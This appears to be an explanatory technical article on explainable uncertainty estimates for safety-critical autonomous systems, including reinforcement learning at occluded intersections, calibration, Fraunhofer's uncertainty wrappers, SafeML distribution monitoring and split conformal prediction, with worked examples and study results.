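# Explainable uncertainty estimates in reinforcement learning for safety-critical autonomous systems

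## Basic ideas of deciding under uncertainty

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Engineers have used it to train controllers for cars, drones and mobile robots, usually in a simulator, where a crash hurts nobody. In its standard form, the trained program outputs only an action, so a person watching it cannot tell a well-founded decision from a guess. This is a serious problem in safety-critical systems, whose errors can injure people. Researchers working on explainable uncertainty estimates aim to solve it by estimating statistically how uncertain the system's perceptions, predictions and expectations are. These estimates must then change the system's behaviour in a way that a person can follow.

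### A truck at a blocked intersection

In *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021) used a traffic simulator to model a driverless truck approaching an intersection where it must yield and obstacles hide part of the crossing road. The truck starts 200 m away and can drive at up to 15 m/s (54 km/h). Once a second it takes one of three actions: stop, cruise (hold the current speed) or go. Cars appear on the crossing road at random times.

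Blocked views cause real crashes too. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) lists three collisions involving driverless Waymo vehicles. A bus hid a passenger car in San Francisco in October 2023, a delivery truck hid a cyclist there in February 2024, and a stopped SUV hid a turning vehicle in Phoenix in April 2024. The injuries were minor, and the reports contain no finding of fault.

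The *agent* is the program that controls the truck. The *state* is the full situation, here the position, speed and heading of every vehicle, and the *observation* is the part of the state that the sensors detect. At an intersection where an obstacle blocks the view, a road that looks empty may have a car behind the obstacle. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, calls this perceptual aliasing, which means that one observation fits several states, which may need different actions. Designers can at least record which areas are hidden. In an early experiment, Isele, Rahimi and colleagues (2017), in *Navigating Occluded Intersections with Autonomous Vehicles using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave their agent a grid map that flagged every hidden cell, so that "no car here" and "no view of this spot" were different inputs.

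The *reward* is the number the agent receives after each step. Hoel and colleagues set it to +10 for getting across, −10 for a collision or a near miss, and 0 otherwise. The *return* is the sum of rewards from now on, with later rewards discounted:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The truck uses a γ of 0.95, so a successful crossing ten seconds away is worth about 6.0 now, and one twenty seconds away is worth about 3.6. Waiting therefore lowers the value of a crossing, even though no reward penalises delay.

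A *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the agent observes to an action. A *value function* gives the expected return under a policy. Its most useful form here is the Q-value, which is the expected return of taking a particular action now and following the policy afterwards. A standard agent computes a Q-value for each of stop, cruise and go, and takes the action with the highest Q-value.

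An expected return is an average, and averages can hide a great deal. In light traffic, the standard agents of Hoel and colleagues drove through at full speed whenever they saw no car. They crossed in about 16 seconds and collided in roughly one test run out of ten. A rough sum shows why training settled there. Nine crossings for every collision give (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10) × 0.95¹⁶, or about 3.5. A cautious crossing that took 24 seconds and never ended in a collision would give 10 × 0.95²⁴, about 2.9. The reckless policy is simply the better one by the reward the designers wrote. (The collision rate itself is artificially high, since the simulated cars ignore the truck and never brake for it.)

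The standard policy also has no way to decline to act. Its neural network computes three Q-values for any input, and the policy picks the action with the largest. The safety argument in *Safety Assurance with Ensemble-based Uncertainty Estimation and overlapping alternative Predictions* (Eilers, Burton and colleagues, 2023) starts from the problem that an agent outputs an action even in states for which its training gives no basis, and that deep networks tend to be overconfident on such inputs. Hoel and colleagues trained their agent with cars driving at up to 15 m/s, then tested it with cars driving at up to 25 m/s. A car 100 m away arrives in 6.7 seconds at 15 m/s, but in 4 seconds at 25 m/s. In one test, a car approached at 23 m/s, the agent selected "go", and the two collided.

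### Chance and ignorance

The hidden car and the speeding car illustrate two sources of uncertainty. Whether a car will emerge from behind the obstacle is, for the agent, a matter of chance. More training would teach it how often cars emerge, but not whether one is coming this time. Researchers call this *aleatoric* uncertainty. The speeding car illustrates *epistemic* uncertainty, a gap in what the agent has learned that training runs with fast cars would fill. Engineers can reduce epistemic uncertainty by collecting more data, but aleatoric uncertainty requires a policy that allows for bad outcomes.

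Whether uncertainty counts as randomness or missing knowledge depends on how one sets up the problem. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, whose outcome is random until someone measures the coin's exact motion and then becomes a matter of knowledge. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that measuring an additional feature can reduce uncertainty that more of the same data would not. At the intersection, the additional measurement is a better view, which the truck can get by edging forward. Isele and colleagues tested this in simulation with a 90 m obstruction. An agent that could only wait or go got across in 26% of trials and collided in 28%. With a third action, creeping forward, the agent got across in 96% and collided in 4%. A hand-written rule with creeping never collided, but it took nearly twice as long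 on average and got across in 88%.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) raises the more basic objection that the literature uses each of the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for several different quantities. "Epistemic uncertainty", for example, has meant a variance, a density and an amount of information, which need not agree. Two experiments that both report epistemic uncertainty may therefore have measured different things, so reports of either kind of uncertainty need to include the formula used.

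Another way to measure uncertainty is to assign a loss to each combination of action and outcome, then take the expected loss of the best action. Suppose that a truck has a loss of 20 if it drives into a car's path, 1 if it stops for an empty road, and 0 if it chooses correctly. If p is the probability that a hidden car is coming, going has an expected loss of 20p and stopping has one of 1 − p. The smaller of the two is the uncertainty, and it peaks at p = 1/21, just under 5%. At p = 50%, where variance is highest, it is about half its peak because the truck should clearly stop. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) calls uncertainty *decision-relevant* if resolving it would change the plan. By that test, much of a perception system's uncertainty does not need to be resolved.

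### Calibration

These calculations assume that the probabilities are right. *Calibration* means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Among all the cases given a probability v, the event happens in a fraction v, so E[y | p(x) = v] = v, where p(x) is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Weather forecasts are the usual example. The table presents three textbook examples as counts, taken in order from *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025), *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) and *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025).

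| Forecast chance of rain | Days with this forecast | Days with rain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100 | 30 | Calibrated |
| 60% | 100 | 60 | Calibrated |
| 90% | 100 | 70 | Overconfident |

Small errors can matter more than the gap in the last row. With the losses above, the truck should go when the probability of a hidden car is below about 5% and stop otherwise. If the estimated probability is 3% but cars come in 8% of such cases, the truck will enter the intersection at an expected loss of 1.6, compared with 0.92 for stopping.

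Calibration is still a modest standard. A system that predicted a 10% chance of collision on every approach would be nearly calibrated for the standard agents in light traffic, yet it could not distinguish a dangerous approach from a safe one. Calibration also depends on the mix of cases. In denser traffic the comparable agent collided in 4% of runs, so the same prediction would be far too high. Measuring how far a system is from calibrated requires separate methods.

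### Four kinds of estimate

Researchers use "uncertainty estimate" for at least four different things, and a good deal of confusion comes from treating them as interchangeable.

The simplest uncertainty estimate is the probability that an output is wrong. If a truck's perception software reports a clear road, the estimate might be a 2% chance that the report is false. Anyone can check such estimates against a record of how often past reports were false.

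A prediction can be a region that should contain the true value, such as the stretch of road where an approaching car will be in two seconds. A wider region means more uncertainty. Coverage is the share of cases in which the region contains the car's true position, and some methods provide a guarantee about it.

For the policy itself, the estimate can be a distribution over returns instead of a single Q-value for each action. For the action "go", that distribution would reflect mostly successful crossings and a small chance of collision. Hoel and colleagues show such a distribution for a run that ended in a crash. It included a small chance, under 10%, of a negative return, which was not apparent from the average. Designers can train an agent directly on the worst outcomes, for instance with CVaR, the average return over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes.

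Finally, distance from the training data is a score for how much the present input differs from past experience. It would flag the car at 23 m/s. The score is not a probability, and a distant input may be harmless. Researchers often approximate it by training several networks and measuring how much they disagree. Eilers and colleagues point out that when the networks vote on actions, they also disagree where several actions are equally good, so a split between "cruise" and "go" on an empty road does not show that the input is unfamiliar.

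### From sensor to action

A driving system passes information along a chain, and an estimate can enter at any link.

| Stage | At the intersection | Where an estimate can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing and perception | Software lists the cars in view | Probability that the list is wrong; distance of the image from the training images |
| Prediction | Software forecasts each car's path | Region that should contain each car |
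| Policy | Agent selects stop, cruise or go | Earlier estimates as extra inputs; distribution over returns for each action |
| Action | Truck brakes or accelerates | A limit beyond which a fallback policy, such as stopping, takes over |

Xu, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Collision Avoidance and Feasibility Guarantees through an Uncertainty Aware Pipeline*, follow uncertainty down the whole chain, although their planner is a conventional optimiser and involves no reinforcement learning. A tracking filter assigns probabilities to the other car's intentions (straight on, left, right). A forecaster turns each intention into a path with a growing position error, and the vehicle's uncertainty about its own position adds to that. The result is a collision probability for each intention:

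P = 1 − Φ(d/σ)

Here d is the expected gap at the closest approach, σ is the combined position error along the line between the vehicles, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a gap of 2 m, an error of 1 m gives a probability of 2.3%, and an error of 2 m gives 16%. Worse sensing therefore makes the planner more cautious, and anyone can follow the calculation. In the example, the other car has a 0.79 probability of going straight. The collision probability for that path is 0.42, above the limit of 0.01, so the planner keeps the vehicle short of the conflict area. The planner had no collisions in simulated trials, compared with 36% for a planner that treated forecasts as certain. The system also ran on small ground robots. The planner acts only on the other car's most likely intention, which is somewhat questionable because an unlikely but dangerous turn affects the decision only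 by widening the position error.

A learned policy can replace the planner in this chain, or a single network can replace the whole chain and map sensor data straight to action. Xu and colleagues object to the single network because its safety margins are implicit in its parameters, where nobody can inspect them. Many experiments with reinforcement learning test only the later parts of the chain. The truck's agent receives the exact positions of all visible cars from the simulator, so the experiment doesn't test how it handles faulty sensors.

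Passing perception uncertainty on to planning seems to help. Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, compared two pipelines on the nuPlan planning benchmark, and the one that did this handled complex scenarios better. They also warn that such planners may be sensitive to badly calibrated inputs. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), however, uncertainty estimates are rarely used in control or planning and serve mainly as a diagnostic.

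### What "explainable" can mean

An uncertainty estimate can be explainable in three senses. A person may be able to tell where it comes from, what it means, or how it changed the system's action.

Explaining an uncertainty estimate can mean explaining where it comes from, what it means or how it affects the action. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) calls for the first, an explanation of why a model is more uncertain on some inputs than on others. For the truck at the intersection, that would mean tracing the estimate to the obstacle, the other car's speed or a dirty camera. Explaining what the estimate means depends on the reader. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) describes how hard it remains to convey variances, probabilities and prediction intervals to people whose grasp of statistics varies widely. Explaining the effect on the action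 means determining whether the truck would have kept going if the estimate had been lower.

A method may meet one of these requirements and fail the others. In one of the truck's test scenes, a car has slowed and may either turn off or drive straight on. The variance of the returns for "go" is 12.0, and any limit below that makes the truck stop, so the variance clearly affects the action. But 12.0 is in squared units of an invented reward scale, which no passenger could interpret, and it doesn't identify the slow car as the cause. The researchers identified the cause by looking at the scene. Conversely, a calibrated warning of a 2% chance of a missed car is easy to understand but doesn't affect the action if no later stage uses it.

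In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the US standards institute NIST, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) distinguish between an explanation that its audience understands and one that correctly reflects how the system produced its output. Kshirsagar, in *Trustworthy AI for Safety-Critical Perception and Decision Systems*, calls these properties plausibility and faithfulness, and warns that a plausible explanation can reassure people while concealing a faulty shortcut. For example, the truck might stop because a car is faster than any in its training data, but display "view blocked". The passenger would accept this explanation because the view is indeed blocked, but an engineer who believed it would move the camera and leave the gap in the training data.

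## Error estimates whose reasons can be read

Large neural networks are hard to interpret, so one way to get a traceable error estimate is to calculate it outside the network. An *uncertainty wrapper* uses conditions that a person can name, such as rain or darkness, to estimate how likely the network's current output is to be wrong. *SafeML* compares recent inputs with the training data to detect when the network is operating in unfamiliar conditions. Both methods date from around 2020 and owe much to Fraunhofer IESE, a German software engineering institute. The methods' inventors and their colleagues ran the main experiments, which are several years old.

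### Building a wrapper

*Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (Kläs and Sembach, 2019) introduced the wrapper with the example of a network that reads traffic signs. To build a wrapper, engineers list factors the vehicle can measure that could spoil the camera image, such as rain, darkness, a dirty lens or the size of the sign in the image. They run the network on labelled images and record whether it was right each time. An algorithm then builds a decision tree from these records. It finds the yes-or-no question about the factors that best separates right outputs from wrong ones, then repeats the search within each resulting group. Each path through the tree ends in a *leaf*, a group of situations with similar error rates.

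The error rates from these first images are unreliable because the algorithm fitted its questions to them. Engineers sort a second, held-out set of labelled images into the leaves and count the errors again. This second set has to match real operation, although the first can contain any amount of bad weather. Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022) used this method for a pedestrian detector in the driving simulator CARLA in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*. They varied the weather evenly across the 1.2 million data points in the first set and sampled the weather for the 400,000 in the second from ten years of German records.

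For each leaf, the wrapper reports an upper bound on the error rate at a chosen confidence level. Kläs and Jöckel, in *Managing Uncertainty for Data-Driven Components*, give an example at 99.99% confidence in which the network reports a 50 km/h speed limit in three situations. The chance of error is below 0.2% in dry weather in Mannheim, Germany, and below 1.7% at the same place with 7 mm of rain an hour. For a car in New York, the bound is 100% because the city is outside the area the engineers built the component for. A bound of 100% means only that the test data provide no assurance either way, not that the network has misread the sign.

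The New York result comes from the wrapper's *scope-compliance* part, which estimates the probability that the network is operating outside its intended conditions. It can be a simple check of GPS coordinates or a measure of similarity to the development data. Kläs and Sembach make the worst-case assumption that outputs outside the scope are never right. An output then counts as right only if the situation is in scope and the network is right there, which gives

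u = 1 − (1 − s)(1 − q)

where s is the probability of being out of scope and q is the bound from the tree. With s at 2% and q at 0.69%, the combined estimate is 2.7%, so about three quarters of the uncertainty comes from the doubt about scope.

### How much evidence a low bound needs

Suppose that a leaf contains n held-out cases, of which the network got k wrong. The exact binomial upper bound is the error rate u at which k or fewer errors would have a probability of only α:

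Σ C(n, i) uⁱ (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = α, summed over i from 0 to k

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases out of n, and the confidence level is 1 − α. With no errors, the formula reduces to u = 1 − α^(1/n). At 99.9% confidence, α is 0.001, so the bound is 0.69% for 1,000 cases without an error and 6.7% for 100. The table applies the formula to an invented tree with four leaves.

| Leaf | Held-out cases | Errors | Observed error rate | Bound at 99.9% |
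|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight, dry | 1,000 | 0 | 0% | 0.69% |
| Daylight, rain | 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 2.4% |
| Dark, dry | 100 | 0 | 0% | 6.7% |
| Dark, rain | 100 | 10 | 10% | 22% |

The network made no errors in the third leaf, but its bound is higher than the second leaf's because the engineers tested only 100 dry nights. A person who reads "dark: up to 6.7%" would naturally conclude that darkness confuses the network, although the tests contain no sign of that. Showing the number of cases next to the bound would prevent this misreading. The problem is likely to be common, since the conditions that hurt a network most can be rare in representative data and hard to collect, as Kläs (2018) points out in *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI*.

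The bounds are deliberately cautious, so they are not strictly calibrated. Among cases with a bound of 0.69%, errors should usually be rarer than 0.69%. Very low bounds also require a lot of data. At the 99.99% confidence level used in the Mannheim example, a bound of 0.2% requires at least 4,600 dry-weather cases without an error.

Several formulas produce such bounds. Kläs and Sembach cite a standard comparison of them, while the later wrapper experiments report a confidence level without naming the formula. The choice matters most at the low error rates that a wrapper should certify. The exact formula used here, the Clopper–Pearson interval, always reaches its stated confidence, whereas the common Wilson interval can fall short in small samples, particularly when the true rate is close to 0 or 100%. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026), which uses bounds on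 perception errors to restrict what an agent may do, uses the exact interval for this reason, although it gives wider bounds.

A confidence level of 99.9% also applies to only one leaf at a time. In a tree with 20 leaves, the chance that at least one bound is too low could be as high as 2%. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) handles this by dividing the permitted chance of failure by the number of groups. For 20 leaves, each bound would then need 99.995% confidence, and 1,000 cases without an error would give an error bound of 0.99% instead of 0.69%. That increase seems modest for a claim about the whole tree.

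### Hard boundaries

A tree's estimate can jump at the boundary between two leaves. If the tree splits on whether a pedestrian is more than 15 m away, a change from 14.9 m to 15.1 m can alter the estimate considerably, although the image looks almost the same. Each bound still holds on average over its leaf, but a vehicle that brakes whenever the estimate passes a limit might brake and release repeatedly as the measured distance fluctuates around 15 m. *A Decision Tree-based Monitoring and Recovery Framework for Autonomous Robots* (2023) adds that sensor noise alone can lead to the wrong decision near a boundary, even where training data are plentiful.

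Gerber and colleagues tested five smoother replacements on their pedestrian detector: a random forest, fuzzy trees, soft trees, groups of fuzzy trees and groups of soft trees. A random forest averages many trees. Fuzzy trees and soft trees send each input down several branches at once, with weights, and the estimate is a weighted average over all the leaves reached. In one example, a pedestrian 8.76 m away counts half towards each of two branches.

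All five replacements smoothed the estimates, but only the random forest predicted errors better than the plain tree, and only slightly. Its Brier score, the mean squared difference between the estimated probability and the outcome (lower is better), was 0.119, compared with 0.122 for the plain tree and 0.162 for the soft tree. All five replacements also showed considerable overconfidence, which the plain tree almost entirely avoided.

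Part of that last difference probably comes from how the researchers measured overconfidence. They compared each estimate with the error rate among inputs that received the same estimate. A soft tree gives almost every input its own value, so most of these groups contain a single input, whose error rate can only be 0 or 100%. Brier scores don't have this problem, and the plain tree did well on them.

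Smoothing has two other drawbacks. It loses the guarantee, because a plain leaf has its own held-out cases to support its bound, but a particular blend of leaves does not. It also makes the result harder to read, since a fuzzy tree with eight levels can spread one input over as many as 256 leaves, while a plain tree sends it down a single path. For a system that people must check, it may be better to keep the plain tree and deal with the flicker afterwards, for instance by releasing the brakes only after the estimate has stayed low for a second or two.

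### Several looks at the same sign

A car approaching a traffic sign photographs it many times, and combining the images should reduce errors. In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) tested this on real photographs of German signs with digitally added rain, haze, dirt and other defects. They used up to ten images per sign and combined the network's answers by voting. The error rate was 7.89% for single images. Voting reduced it to 5.57% on average, and to 3.69% by the tenth image.

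It is hard to estimate how uncertain the vote is. If three images each have a 10% chance of error, multiplying gives 0.1%, but this assumes that the errors are independent. They are not if, for example, dirt on the lens spoils all three images in the same way. In the experiment, multiplication was by far the most overconfident of the methods tested, while always using the highest individual estimate was far too cautious.

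Groß and colleagues instead built a second tree with four additional factors: the share of images that agree with the vote, the number of images so far, the number of different answers, and the summed certainty of the agreeing images. The Brier score fell from 0.0661 for single images to 0.0356. Slightly over half of that improvement came from the voting, since attaching the old estimates to the voted answers lowered the score to 0.0498. The new wrapper assigned its lowest bound, 0.72% at 99.9% confidence, to 65.9% of cases. The single-image wrapper's lowest bound was more than twice as high and covered about half as many cases.

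The 0.72% is probably less reliable than it looks, because a binomial bound treats every image as an independent trial. The roughly 110,000 held-out images showed only 392 recorded approaches to a sign, each reused with 28 different weather settings. Errors during one approach tend to occur together, so the objection to multiplying estimates applies here too. The wrapper showed no measurable overconfidence on a separate set of recordings, which is some reassurance.

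Every image in the experiment came from the intended conditions, so the experiment did not test the scope-compliance part of the wrapper, which should detect unfamiliar environments. Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) left this part out for the same reason in *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, where they wrapped networks that identify white blood cells. It has therefore been tested much less than the tree.

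### Using the bound

*Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (Groß, Adler and colleagues, 2022) shows how a bound can change what a vehicle does. Its example is a conventional controller, without reinforcement learning, that keeps a safe gap to the vehicle ahead. The gap depends on how hard that vehicle can brake, which depends on the friction between its tyres and the road. A learned model estimates this friction.

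The dangerous error is to underestimate the leading vehicle's friction coefficient. At 20 m/s, that vehicle needs about 51 m to stop if the coefficient is 0.4 and about 25 m if it is 0.8. If the model estimates 0.4 when the true value is 0.8, the follower allows for about 25 m of braking distance that the leader won't need.

In the simplest design, the controller discards the estimate when its uncertainty exceeds a fixed limit and assumes the highest possible friction, which gives the longest gap. A finer design uses a separate uncertainty for every possible friction value and picks a value whose uncertainty is within the limit. Either design can relax the limit when a collision would do less harm, for example at very low speed. In simulation, taking the situation into account allowed shorter gaps. An engineer can trace a longer gap to an uncertainty that exceeded its limit, and from there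 to a leaf such as "heavy rain".

### SafeML

A wrapper evaluates one output at a time, from factors that engineers thought to list. Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues (2020), in *SafeML*, took a different approach, which is to ask whether a batch of recent inputs looks like the training data. For each input feature, SafeML calculates the *empirical cumulative distribution* F(x), the share of values at or below x. It does this once for the training data and again for each live batch, then measures the distance between the two curves. Two common distances are

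Kolmogorov–Smirnov: the largest value of |F_train(x) − F_live(x)|

Wasserstein: the area between the two curves, ∫ |F_train(x) − F_live(x)| dx

Suppose the speeds of cars in the training data are spread evenly between 5 and 15 m/s, and those of live cars between 10 and 20 m/s. Half the training cars but none of the live cars drive at 10 m/s or slower, so the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is 0.5. The Wasserstein distance is 5 m/s, the amount by which the speeds have shifted. If the live cars drove at 30 to 40 m/s, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance would reach its maximum of 1, while the Wasserstein distance would be 25 m/s.

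Engineers set thresholds on the distance in advance. If the distance is below the lower threshold, the system uses the network's output. If it is slightly above that threshold, the system collects more data before deciding. If it is well above, the system hands control to a person or another controller.

This works only if distance predicts accuracy, and the first results were mixed. On a small artificial dataset, Aslansefat and colleagues converted distances into estimates of accuracy and compared them with the lowest accuracy measured in repeated tests. For four good classifiers, the lowest accuracy was between 97% and almost 100%, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov estimate was about 93%, slightly too low. The estimates were furthest off for a poor classifier, where a warning mattered most. Its lowest accuracy was 51%, but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov estimate was 77%, and the estimate from one combined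 distance was 99%.

SafeML's theory gives a reason to expect such failures. It adapts a formula for how often a classifier confuses two overlapping classes, replacing the classes with training data and live data. The resulting distance measures how easily the two sets of data can be told apart, not how many errors the network makes. A change in a feature that the network ignores therefore increases the distance without causing errors. The network can also make errors when the distance is zero, if it is bad at familiar inputs.

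### Setting the thresholds

The original method did not specify how many samples to collect or where to set the thresholds. In *Keep your Distance*, Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2022) proposed a procedure for choosing both and tested it in CARLA on classifiers that labelled a simulated driver as safe, moderate or dangerous. A statistical calculation gave a minimum of 91 samples, which they increased to 120, or four seconds of simulation at 30 frames per second. With three classifiers, the average Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance from the training data was three to four times as large for misclassified data as for correctly classified data.

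That is encouraging, but the test of the thresholds was easy because it compared only batches in which every answer was wrong with batches in which at least 80% were right. Even so, the balance of correct to false alarms was much worse for the dangerous driver than for the moderate one. On traffic signs, distance completely separated right from wrong answers, but most of the wrong answers involved a type of sign that the researchers had deliberately left out of the training data.

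A year later, much the same team found serious faults in these thresholds. Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2023), in *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate*, blurred traffic-sign images with artificial fog and frost and checked which batches each threshold rejected. With the 2022 thresholds, one distance rejected nothing and missed 104 bad batches. The Wasserstein distance missed none, but 353 of its 517 rejections were false. After the team retuned the thresholds, every distance still missed at least 100 bad batches.

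They replaced the threshold with a curve that converts a distance into an expected error rate at run time. To fit it, they mixed clean and corrupted images in varying proportions and recorded the distance and the share of wrong answers for each mixture. Using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the new method rejected 139 batches, of which 16 were false alarms, and missed 15 bad ones. This test used the same kinds of corruption as the images used to fit the curve. When the team switched to motion blur and loss of focus, the method missed no bad batches, but 5 of its 13 rejections were false alarms, and there were too few batches to conclude much.

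The team suggests using the curve to supply the number that a wrapper's scope-compliance part needs, but none of their experiments tests the combination. Four members of the team had helped extend the distances to time-series forecasts in 2022, with two measures, StaDRe for reliability and StaDRo for robustness. According to *Q-SafeML* (2025), which extends SafeML to quantum machine learning, choosing thresholds is still a challenge, although there are several proposals for adjusting them automatically.

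### The cost of waiting

SafeML needs a batch of samples, which takes time to collect. At 10 samples per second, a batch of 100 takes 10 seconds, during which a vehicle at 15 m/s travels 150 m. The truck from the previous section starts 200 m from its intersection, so it would have 50 m left when its first batch was complete, and would need 37.5 m to stop if it braked at 3 m/s². The speeding car from the same example would reach the crossing after 4 seconds, before the batch was complete.

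A moving window over the latest 100 samples responds sooner to a large change. Suppose the threshold is a Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance of 0.2 and the change would eventually produce a distance of 0.5. The distance grows in proportion to the share of new samples in the window, so it reaches 0.2 when 40 of the 100 are new. That takes 4 seconds, or 60 m of travel.

Smaller batches take less time to collect but are noisier. If conditions have not changed, chance alone produces a distance above 0.13 in about 5% of batches of 100 independent samples. For batches of 25, that distance rises to 0.26, so the threshold would have to be higher and would miss smaller changes. Successive video frames are also far from independent, so the 120 frames that Farhad and colleagues collected in 4 seconds contain less information than 120 independent observations. Doubling the frame rate would therefore cut the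 delay by less than half.

A wrapper can estimate the risk without this delay, even for the first image in heavy rain, if someone listed rain as a factor and the held-out data contained enough examples of it.

### What a person can read

| | Uncertainty wrapper | SafeML |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the number | Upper bound on the chance that this output is wrong | Difference between recent inputs and training inputs |
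| Visible reason | The answers along one path of the tree | The features whose distributions have moved |
| Data needed at run time | One input | A batch, 50 to 120 in the experiments above |
| Conditions that nobody listed | Left to the scope-compliance part | Detectable if they change a monitored feature |

The path through a wrapper's tree explains the estimate with conditions such as "raining, dark, sign smaller than 20 pixels". *A Decision Tree-based Monitoring and Recovery Framework for Autonomous Robots* explains robot failures in the same way, by listing every condition on the path. Such an explanation is faithful to the estimate because these conditions alone determined it. It is less reliable as an account of the network. Errors may be more frequent in rain because wet roads reflect headlights, and the network may have read this sign correctly. The additional factors in the time-series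 wrapper are also readable, but "seven of ten images agree" does not identify a cause that an engineer could fix.

SafeML's warnings are easiest to understand when its features have names, as in "Cars are 5 m/s faster than in training." Images are harder because single pixels mean little, so Farhad and colleagues took 100 features from the last layer of the network and compressed them into 11 abstract combinations. These can show a person that the images have changed, but not whether the reason is fog or a scratched lens. Using the network's own features also makes the method less independent of the network it monitors. And since the method averages the distance over all features, a large change in one can go unnoticed if the other ten stay the same.

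Fraunhofer IESE's *DIN SPEC 92005* describes a German specification on uncertainty in machine learning, public since January 2024, that uses wrappers as an example. *Q-SafeML* reports that the specification also cites SafeML. This is not quite an independent endorsement, since Fraunhofer IESE helped write the specification and supplied the deputy chairman.

### No test with a learned policy so far

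Neither method appears to have a published test with a reinforcement-learning agent that receives the estimate and acts on it. The experiments above concern traffic signs, pedestrians, simulated drivers, blood cells and network traffic. *Q-SafeML* lists further uses of SafeML in robotics and drone inspection but mentions no reinforcement-learning agent. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025), which uses such monitoring in the safety analysis of whole systems, says the drones inspected offshore wind turbine blades. A test with a learned policy may exist elsewhere, but the evidence for both methods so far comes from perception and classification.

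Results from perception may not carry over to reinforcement learning, because a policy influences what the sensors record. Suppose a wrapper has a leaf for pedestrians more than 15 m away in the rain, and most of the leaf's held-out cases were at 16 to 18 m. A policy that learns to stop early in the rain will see most pedestrians at 22 to 25 m, where the detector probably makes more errors. These cases fall in the same leaf, but its bound no longer describes them. Engineers would have to collect new held-out data with the trained policy in control, and again after every major change to the policy.

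SafeML has a similar difficulty. A policy that drives more slowly, or keeps further from other vehicles, changes the distribution of its own inputs. This caution may increase the statistical distance between those inputs and the training data, and a system that responds to the increase with still more caution could end up at a standstill.

A more practical obstacle is that the truck's simulator leaves out perception, so there is no network to wrap. Training a policy together with either method would require simulated camera images, a detector that makes realistic errors, and weather that affects both. CARLA can supply the images and the weather, but the detector has to come from elsewhere. Gerber and colleagues, for example, ran an existing detector, YOLOv3, on CARLA's images. Rendering and analysing images at every step would also slow each training run.

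## Conformal prediction and its coverage guarantee

An uncertainty wrapper estimates how likely an output is to be wrong. To pass a pedestrian safely, a vehicle also needs an estimate of how far the person might be from the forecast position. *Conformal prediction* uses past forecast errors to size a region around each new forecast so that the region contains the true outcome with a chosen probability, called its coverage. It works with any forecaster, however poor. The coverage guarantee is proved mathematically rather than inferred from experiments, but it is narrower than the phrase "90% guaranteed" suggests.

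### From past errors to a circle

Suppose that a forecaster predicts where a pedestrian will be in two seconds. The simplest version of the method, *split conformal prediction*, requires recorded encounters that the forecaster did not train on, because errors on its own training data would be too small. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give a general procedure, which works as follows for a pedestrian:

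1. Run the forecaster on each recorded encounter and measure the distance between the forecast and actual positions.
2. Sort these n errors from smallest to largest.
3. For a target coverage of 1 − α, take the error with rank k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
4. Draw a circle with that radius around every new forecast.

With 99 errors and a target of 90%, k is 0.9 × 100 = 90, so the radius is the 90th smallest error. If that error is 0.8 m, every new forecast gets a circle with a radius of 0.8 m.

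The guarantee follows from ranking the new pedestrian's error, which is still unknown, among the 99 old ones. If nothing distinguishes the new encounter from the old ones, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The circle contains the pedestrian if the rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of exactly 90%. (Ties between errors can only raise the coverage.) Because this reasoning depends only on ranks, the errors can follow any distribution. With only 8 old errors, the formula gives the ninth smallest, which does not exist, so the method has to return an infinite circle. A finite circle therefore requires at least 9 old errors for a 90% target and at least 99 for a 99% target.

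A bad forecaster makes the circles larger but doesn't reduce the coverage. Engineers can make the circles more useful, while keeping the same guarantee, by changing how they measure errors, for example by dividing each error by the forecaster's estimate of its typical size. If the 90th smallest ratio is 1.6, a person standing still, with an estimated error of 0.2 m, gets a circle with a radius of 0.32 m, and a runner with an estimated error of 1 m gets one with a radius of 1.6 m.

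The 90% is also an average over all the sets of 99 errors the engineers might have collected, and they have only one. For independent encounters without ties, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the true coverage varies between such sets with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points for 99 errors and about 1 point for 999. Their formula gives a 6% chance that the true coverage is below 85% with 99 errors. Unlike plain conformal prediction, uncertainty wrappers attach a confidence level to each bound to guard against an unlucky sample.

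### Exchangeability

The proof assumes that the new error is equally likely to have any rank. This follows from *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the 100 errors is equally likely. Independent encounters under the same conditions are exchangeable. So are encounters drawn at random from a fixed pool without replacement, even though each draw affects the next.

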